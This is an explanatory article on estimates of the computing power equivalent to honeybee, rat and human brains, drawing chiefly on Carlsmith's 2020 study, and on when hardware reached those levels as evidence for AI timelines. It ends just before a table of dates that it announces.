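# Computing power equal to honeybee, rat and human brains, and what it says about AI timelines

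## What does it mean for a computer to match a brain?

Brain-compute parity is the point at which a computer, or a computer at a given price, can do as many operations per second as researchers estimate a given brain requires. Since the late 1980s, forecasters have made such estimates for animals from insects to humans and compared them with the hardware on sale. They treat the date of parity as evidence about when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. Much of the later work relies on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared the main methods of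 estimating the human brain's requirement.

### Spikes and FLOP

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends them along its axon, a long fibre that splits at the far end. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage between inside and outside. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and if it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon. This process of combining inputs and then spiking or staying silent is the neuron's "firing decision". The axon's branches end at synapses, which are connections to other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of that shift as a single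 number, the synaptic weight, and attribute much of learning to changes in these weights. Brains also signal in other ways, including through chemicals that drift past many cells at once and direct electrical links between neighbouring cells.

Engineers rate computers in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a machine does each second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Checking the total on a supermarket receipt with twenty lines, each a quantity times a price, takes twenty multiplications and nineteen additions, or 39 FLOP. A shopper who spends five seconds on each step works at 0.2 FLOP/s and finishes in a little over three minutes. A V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. Both need 39 FLOP to check the receipt, but the V100's top rate is between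 fourteen and fifteen orders of magnitude higher, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would let a computer do the brain's tasks, however the brain does them, so his estimates don't assume that neurons do arithmetic. There is little neuroscience to support any figure in FLOP/s, because how the brain processes information is still poorly understood. Carlsmith counts the experts' agreement on that as one of the clearest lessons of his investigation.

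### Four claims behind one word

The claim that a computer has "reached the mouse" or "matched the human brain" could mean any of four things: the hardware has enough raw speed; it could run a simulation of the brain; it could run some program, perhaps not yet written, that does the brain's tasks; or such a program already exists. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

A computer can be fast enough to simulate a brain but have too little memory to do it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia GPU, calculates that fast but holds only 288 gigabytes. The model therefore needs four to seven of these chips just to fit, and they must exchange spikes quickly enough that none of them has to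 wait. Memory has also grown more slowly than processing power in top supercomputers. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and the American El Capitan in 2024, processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold. One brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the synaptic weights. No such memory was available, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and communication to keep every FLOP/s busy, and comparing them directly with the speed on a chip's data sheet ignores whether the chip meets that assumption.

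Even if the simulation fits, it may do nothing that a brain does. In 2024, a group led by Lu ran a human-scale model on 14,000 GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility tests, which simplify the neurons and rely on wiring that nobody has fully measured. The field's goal is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from imitation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

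A program can also do a brain's tasks without containing anything like a neuron, as chess programs do for one narrow task. This is the sense of matching a brain that matters for forecasting AI. Even in this sense, saying that a computer can match a brain means only that a suitable program could exist. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A single modern GPU is easily fast enough to run a model of that size. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith reports, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, and Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, thought that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. By 2025 there were models that reproduced particular behaviours. So for decades nobody had a program that fully simulated about the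 simplest nervous system that biologists study closely, even though the hardware was sufficient. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the human brain. Enough FLOP/s would mean that superintelligent aliens, restricted to our computers, could match the brain, but it would tell us very little about when humans will do so.

### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith argues that asking for *the* number of FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain is an ill-posed question, and explains why with an analogy. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and the only such bridge you know of is steel. You can study what a given amount of steel does in it, work out how many bricks would do the same, and conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. This doesn't tell you the smallest number that would do, because you looked at only one bridge and never worked out the limits of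 bridge-building. You also can't say how many bricks the steel bridge equals without specifying whether you mean equal in weight, strength, price or something else.

The same gap exists for brains, and Carlsmith considers several ways to fill it. The most natural is to ask how few FLOP/s could do everything a brain does, by any method. That question is clear enough, but the brain is weak evidence about the answer. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the machinery a person uses, and nobody knows how much other thinking could be done as efficiently. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that the brain does at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, and that doing so takes up most of its resources. If so, the minimum would be closer to estimates based on the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

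Another definition is the fewest FLOP/s that do the tasks *in the way the brain does them*, but this number depends on how close the likeness must be. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A copy that plays "the way the 6502 does it" might have to reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates, or just the overall layout of the chip. These are all correct descriptions of the same chip, but each gives a different count of operations. The most detailed description can greatly overstate the requirement: a transistor-by-transistor simulation of a V100 would take many more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the V100 itself performs. Counting the brain's own "operations" raises the same problem, because ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, and someone has to choose which to count.

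Another option is to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built system that does these tasks will use. Carlsmith thinks this question bears most directly on AI timelines, but the answer depends on what researchers discover, which we can't determine by studying brains.

So Carlsmith asks the more modest question of how much computing power would be *enough*, given the right software. The study's best-known conclusion is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. This could be true even if the first AGI runs on a hundredth of that, or needs a hundred times more because its designers found only an inefficient program. Refuting it would require showing that no program could do the brain's tasks with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is very hard. It is generally easier to argue that some amount of computing power is enough than that a brain's tasks strictly require it.

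Researchers estimate the computing power needed to match a brain in two main ways. With the mechanistic method, they add up the computation needed to model the brain's synapses and neurons, but this count can miss something the brain depends on. With the functional method, they take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain, though that part may be unlike the rest.

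### Running a system and training one

"Given the right software" is a big condition, and in machine learning, producing that software takes computation, measured in FLOP. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A speech recogniser guesses the words in a recording and is then given the right answer; after millions of rounds it transcribes reliably. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained by playing about five million games against itself. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a system, while running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate it once it is finished.

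Training a network can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more. Carlsmith cites these figures from OpenAI researchers. OpenAI calculates training compute by multiplying the operations in one pass through the network by three, because each training step also works backwards through the network to correct it, and then by the number of pictures and the number of times the network goes through the whole set. Carlsmith's rounded figures imply that the network was shown a picture roughly 300 million times during training. Each showing takes more computation in a larger network. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a rule of thumb that a single pass takes roughly two FLOP for each connection in the network.

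A computer that does 10¹⁰ FLOP/s can run ResNet-152 at one picture a second, so it has enough compute to run the model. Training ResNet-152 from scratch on the same machine would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, while a V100 at full speed would take 28 hours. Similarly, a computer that matches a brain might be able to run a finished system that developers are still far from being able to produce. Money can close much of the gap, since a developer can spread training over many chips for months, but data and ideas can be harder to buy.

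Some later forecasts also use brain estimates to work out roughly how much computation it would take to train a brain-sized system. Training means running a system a great many times, so these forecasts start with the computation needed to run the system. A quantity from biology used to guess what advanced AI will need is called a biological anchor.

### Why forecasters look at bees and rats

Nobody can test the human estimate directly until someone builds a system with a human brain's abilities and measures how much computing it uses, which would be too late for a forecast. Smaller brains allow an earlier check. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts the honeybee at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, not counting any computation inside individual neurons. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about that much to process one picture a second. Computers this fast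 are common, and biologists have studied what bees can learn for decades, so a forecaster can compare bees with programs that use the same amount of computing. If the best programs do far less than a bee, either the estimate is too low or the software is not yet good enough. If they match a bee with much less computing, the bee estimate is too high, and the human one may be too.

Rats have a cerebral cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain that humans and other mammals have but insects lack, so we can use them to test whether reasoning that works for an insect brain also applies to a brain more like ours.

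Neither the honeybee nor the rat is a clean test case. Carlsmith points out that the tasks researchers can set a rat in the laboratory are mostly very simple, so they provide limited evidence about anything more complex. Direct knowledge of the two brains is also limited. Zanichelli and colleagues cover the roundworm, zebrafish larva, fruit fly, mouse and human, but not the honeybee or the rat. A forecaster who wants to know how well a model of a real insect or rodent brain performs therefore has to rely on results from the fly or the mouse.

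## How much computing does the work of a human brain require?

Carlsmith estimated how much computing the human brain's work requires in four ways, and the results range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to more than 10²¹. Besides the mechanistic and functional methods, he used the brain's energy supply to look for an upper limit (the limit method) and the speed at which signals move around the brain as evidence of its computing power (the communication method). He trusts the mechanistic method most.

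### Adding up synapses and neurons

The mechanistic method leaves out most of the brain's biology because simulating every molecule would take far too much computing. Carlsmith justifies this by arguing that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as the neuron could replace it, however much chemistry the model omits. Replacing every relevant cell with such a model would produce a program that does the brain's tasks.

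Most of the cost then comes from two sums:

(synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions)

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total for synapses | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10² | 10⁶ |
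| Total for firing decisions | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

The synapse count is 10¹¹ neurons (86 billion, rounded up) multiplied by an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Carlsmith bases the spike rate mainly on how much energy spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike is based on the simplest model of a synapse, in which the computer does one addition when a spike arrives, adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the channels that a spike opens close again over some milliseconds, and the timing can affect whether the neuron fires. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this in 2010. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

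The computing needed for a firing decision depends on which model of a neuron is good enough. The simplest is the unit that most deep learning systems use, which adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, it needs 100 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons and needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10⁴ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10⁶ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, firing decisions would therefore take about 10¹³, 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on the model.

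In Carlsmith's estimate, neurons require as much computing as synapses, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer of them. This is because he budgets for a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most once a second, but for a neuron at every time step, between 100 and 10,000 times a second. Budgeting for every synapse each millisecond would raise the starting figure to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

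Learning also takes computation, since synaptic weights change with experience. Carlsmith's best guess is that another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover it, partly because common learning rules need little computation. In deep learning, for example, the backward pass that corrects a network takes about as much computation as the forward pass that runs it. Adding this budget for learning to the other two gives 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he thinks the inputs are too rough for the factor of three to matter.

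He adds no computing for the brain's other signals, most of which are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of some larger signalling molecules. The brain's non-neuronal cells may also process information, but there are only about as many of them as neurons, so assuming that each does as much computing as a neuron would roughly double the total.

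So the mechanistic range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Its ends aren't strict bounds, and the two halves of the table don't confirm each other. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that one or two extra orders of magnitude would cover the complications he considered. Earlier estimates add little independent support because most multiply the same quantities. Bostrom got 10¹⁷ operations per second in 1998 by assuming 100 spikes a second and five bits per spike, while Tegmark got 10¹⁵ in 2017 by assuming one spike a second. All these figures are wrong if counting spikes through synapses is the wrong approach.

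The V100 chip shows how far off this kind of counting might be. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's real speed. An estimate based on synapses could be too high in the same way if the brain uses large groups of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity. It could also be too low. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and using that network for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure more convincing, but he doesn't think they settle the matter.

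### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids having to decide which biological details matter. Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The retina starts to process what the eye sees, and its output travels along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons, to other parts of the brain. Moravec treated each axon as reporting on edges and movement in one patch of the visual field. From his work on robot vision, he knew that detecting an edge or a movement took a computer about 100 calculations. He assumed ten detections per second, since people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that:

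10⁶ axons × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Multiplying by 10,000 instead would give 10¹³.

Scaling Moravec's estimate for the retina up to the whole brain gives anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵, depending on the multiplier. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. Even the weight ratio is uncertain, because Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina's weight is twenty times Moravec's. Anders Sandberg, who has also estimated the brain's computing needs, preferred to scale by neurons, arguing that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume. Moravec replied that the retina's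 neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons overstates the retina's share of the brain.

A more basic problem is that the retina does more than Moravec included. It adjusts to different light levels, suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another, and compensates for the delay in seeing a moving object. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes a retina produces, and these networks need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith estimates that one by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) implies 10¹³ FLOP/s for a whole retina, and one by Batty and colleagues (2017) implies 10¹⁴. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

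These higher figures depend heavily on how many axons the network's computation is divided among. The 2019 network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict even a single axon's output, but predicting more axons adds very little because they share most of the network. Carlsmith's estimate divides the computation among 2,500 axons, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s each. Dividing it among the five to fifteen axons in a typical experiment would give around 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s each and make the estimate for the brain about 200 times higher.

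It is also doubtful that the retina's job takes this much computing. The 2019 network works on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half as much computing, an image classifier can identify the objects in ten colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier presumably has to detect edges along the way, as the retina does. The spike-predicting networks may therefore be much larger than necessary, and Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence for a requirement above 10¹⁷.

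### Scaling up from image recognition

Image classifiers provide another starting point, because some of what they learn resembles processing in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. For example, units in a classifier's early layers respond to lines at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Carlsmith uses the classifier EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the correct label about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. The classifier uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

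To get from there to a whole brain, you multiply by how many times more computing it would take to match human recognition in every respect, then divide by the share of the brain used for recognition. Nobody knows either number, so Carlsmith tries three combinations.

| Estimate | Share of the brain | Extra computing | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
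| Middle | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The low estimate assumes that a tenth of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of recognition, and the high one assumes a hundredth of V1's. Extra computing is necessary because people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. When researchers tested recognition systems on new photographs of objects in less typical settings, performance fell by 40 to 45%. A larger classifier that handles such pictures better uses about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

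The share of the brain is even less certain, and it may not have a true value. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, V1's activity also reflects how the animal is moving. In a study of 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image on display explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

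Eric Drexler, who writes on advanced technology, made the same kind of calculation for speech recognition and translation. One speech recogniser approached human accuracy with 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the human equivalent occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. He compared a translation system with 1% of the brain and got 10¹³ FLOP/s. He concluded that a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain. These figures depend on the same two guesses, about how much of the brain does the job and how closely the software matches it.

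This is why Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one. He still finds the functional method somewhat reassuring that the mechanistic range isn't far too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s based on EfficientNet-B2 would require assuming that the network does less than a thousandth of the work done by 1% of V1. That seems too little, given how well networks of this kind predict the activity of V1's neurons.

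### A ceiling from the brain's energy

The limit method starts from the fact that the brain runs on about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Physics doesn't allow the total disorder, or entropy, of the computer and its surroundings to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate, and the computer does this by giving off heat. The minimum for each bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvins, this gives:

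1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

So the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The true maximum is probably somewhat lower, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

Converting bits into FLOP takes further assumptions. Suppose the brain does arithmetic the way our computers do. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns sixteen bits into eight, so it erases at least eight, and the ceiling would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Multiplying two such numbers with an efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits, including the intermediate results, which would lower the ceiling to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

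But the brain may not work like that, and useful computation doesn't always have to erase much information. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to recover the inputs from the outputs. For example, the product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so finding them doesn't require erasing anything, yet our computers would need a huge number of FLOP to do it for a large number. If the brain also computed while erasing very little, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s might not be enough to match it.

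To rule this out, Carlsmith needs two claims. The first is that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, or at least uses as much energy as erasing one would. The second is that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Several of the experts he consulted found both plausible. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception discards a great deal of information. Trillions of photons reach your eye, and you may only need them to tell whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

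The stronger evidence is how much energy the brain uses for simple operations. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Even a single molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do the work of one FLOP. That would put the brain's computing power below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, disagreed. He thought that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and might play a part in its computation.

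Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He says the arguments he finds most persuasive, about how much energy the brain uses, barely depend on Landauer's principle, so the ceiling rests on expert judgement about biology as well as on that physical law.

### Counting messages

One test of how fast a computer moves data around has it search a large random network of points joined by lines, or edges. The score is the number of edges it follows each second, known as traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, so that each spike crossing a synapse follows one edge:

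1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared this with the Sequoia supercomputer, which then held the record at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. On this measure, the brain was about one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

The comparison assumes that following an edge is about as demanding as passing on a spike, and that synapses carry spikes as often as the average neuron fires. Each point in the test network has about 32 connections, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, because the difficulty of a search depends mostly on the total number of edges.

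AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) converts the result into FLOP/s using the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers, and arrives at about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because Carlsmith's calculation also starts by multiplying synapses by spikes per second. The two differ in how many FLOP they assign to each spike. Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100, while AI Impacts' conversion in effect assigns about 500, because the supercomputers can do about 500 FLOP for every edge they follow. The 500 figure reflects how engineers design supercomputers, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio.

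A rough comparison that Christiano suggested to Carlsmith points the other way. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 GPU moves about 10¹² bytes per second to and from memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution and chip designers are about equally good at balancing communication and computation, the brain should do no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Memory complicates this, because storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take thousands of V100s, which together would have far more computing power. Carlsmith puts little weight on either estimate, though he thinks the approach deserves more work.

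### Emulating a brain is a different target

Many of the much higher estimates are for emulating a brain in detail, rather than for doing the same work. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, with estimates of the computing needed at different levels of detail. The three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts. The 10¹⁸ model is a network of spiking neurons. The 10²² model also tracks the electrical state of the neurons' membranes, and the 10²⁵ model adds the chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism. The roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

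These are rough figures too. Carlsmith notes that the 10¹⁸ estimate doesn't seem to fit the method behind the rest of the table, since 10¹⁵ components, each using 10 FLOP per step at 1,000 steps a second, would require 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. He also suspects that the people who chose to attend a workshop on brain emulation were not typical neuroscientists.

An emulation has to reproduce a brain's workings, which a program that only matches the brain's performance does not have to do. Grace makes this distinction when comparing Sandberg and Bostrom's figures with others. Someone could therefore consistently believe that emulating a person takes 10²² FLOP/s and that doing a person's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A successful emulation could also do the brain's tasks, so enough computing power for the emulation would be enough for the tasks too.

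The estimate depends heavily on whether the goal is to simulate a brain or to do its work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is a tenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough to do the work of a human brain.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that they need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. The lower figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by one spike a second and one FLOP per spike gives this figure, as does running Izhikevich's model for every neuron. It is also within the range of the visual cortex estimates. The higher figure is based mostly on the experts' arguments about energy.

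These statements express personal confidence, and they are weaker than the single number people often quote from the study. "More likely than not" allows a chance of nearly one half that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little. The requirement could then be 10¹⁶ or 10²⁰, and the study's headline conclusions don't give separate probabilities for the values in that range. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscientists have no consensus estimate that he could have used instead.

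## When did computers reach the level of a honeybee, a rat and a human?

The fastest supercomputers reached the raw speed of a honeybee brain around 1989, a rat brain around 1999 and a human brain around 2011, based on a mid-range estimate of each brain's speed. Single chips reached each level about twelve years later. A thousand dollars' worth of hardware has passed the bee and the rat but probably not the human. Computers do much worse when compared on memory instead of speed.

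### One formula for three brains

The mechanistic method works for any animal whose neurons and synapses someone has counted. Eleni Shor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as guicost, applied it to the honeybee during an internship at Open Philanthropy, using the ranges that Carlsmith had chosen for the human brain. The middle of each range, counting in factors of ten, is 0.3 spikes per second at each synapse, 10 FLOP per spike, and 10⁴ FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions. For a bee with a million neurons and a billion synapses, this gives:

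Synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

Firing decisions: 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The same parameters give these results for all three brains:

| | Honeybee | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses × 0.3 × 10 | 3 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons × 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
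| Central estimate (FLOP/s) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Low estimate | 2 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| High estimate | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The low and high estimates use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges for all three parameters. For the human brain, they also use 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses instead of the central estimate's 3 × 10¹⁴.

By the central estimates, a rat brain needs about 250 times as much computing as a bee's, and a human brain about 600 times as much as a rat's. Firing decisions account for three quarters of the bee's total but only half of the human's, because the bee has fewer synapses per neuron. The bee estimate therefore depends mostly on how much computing a single neuron needs.

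Nobody has shown that a bee's neurons have the same parameters as a human's. guicost assumed they do because the basic anatomy of the neuron looks broadly similar, but was very uncertain whether that was reasonable. Carlsmith worked out the spike rate from the human brain's energy supply, which is not direct evidence about insects.

### Checking the counts

The figure of one million neurons for the honeybee is rounded. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*, a study of a tiny wasp, gives 960,000 and cites the biologists Menzel and Giurfa, who were also guicost's source. An older count, in Witthöft's *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene* (1967), is somewhat lower. Witthöft cut a worker bee's brain into slices six thousandths of a millimetre thick, drew the cell nuclei from one half of the brain on paper, counted them and doubled the result. This gave 851,458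 cells, with an error of up to 15% either way, partly because a nucleus cut in two could appear in two slices. A little over 5% of the cells were glia, which are non-neuronal brain cells, leaving about 810,000 neurons, the number that *Arthropod spatial cognition* uses. About half of the cells were in the optic lobes, which process vision.

Researchers can now count brain cells more quickly by breaking the brain up into a liquid, staining the nuclei with a fluorescent dye and counting the nuclei in small samples. Barrett and Godfrey (2026) used this method in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* and found that females of a solitary desert bee, *Centris pallida*, had 1.44 million brain cells on average and males 0.89 million. Another published count for the western honeybee is 613,000 neurons. Replacing the figure of one million with 613,000 or 1.44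 million would change the computing power needed for firing decisions to 6 × 10⁹ or 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That difference hardly matters, because the high estimate for the bee is thousands of times the low one.

The best check on the synapse count comes from the fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of an adult female fly from electron microscope images, reconstructing 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, or about 390 per neuron. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the whole brain, which would be about 930 per neuron. The neuron count is also uncertain. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted stained nuclei and found 199,380 neurons in the fly, which would reduce the 930 to about 650. On all three figures, the 1,000 synapses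 per neuron assumed for the bee looks a little high.

The density of synapses suggests the opposite. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the tissue where the fly's neurons connect. A bee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre, or a billion cubic micrometres, so at the fly's density it could hold up to 7.4 billion synapses. The true number would be lower, since cell bodies take up some of that space. The number also depends on what counts as a synapse, because one release site in a fly's brain often signals to several neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each link separately.

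The lowest of these neuron and synapse counts give about 7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the bee, and a million neurons with 7.4 billion synapses give about 3 × 10¹⁰. Better anatomical data has therefore left the central estimate roughly unchanged, and most of the uncertainty is about how much computing each neuron and synapse needs.

The rat's synapse count is less certain. The count of 200 million neurons comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, who in 2005 introduced the method of counting stained nuclei in liquid. The usual figure of about 4.5 × 10¹¹ synapses works out to about 2,200 per neuron. Common figures for the mouse are 71 million neurons and 10¹² synapses, or about 14,000 per neuron. A mouse is unlikely to have twice as many synapses as an animal with nearly three times as many neurons, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. If the rat had as many synapses per neuron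 as the mouse figures imply, matching its brain would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 3 × 10¹².

### When hardware passed each level

The table below shows approximately when each kind of hardware reached the central estimates. The dates in brackets show when supercomputers passed the low and high estimates.

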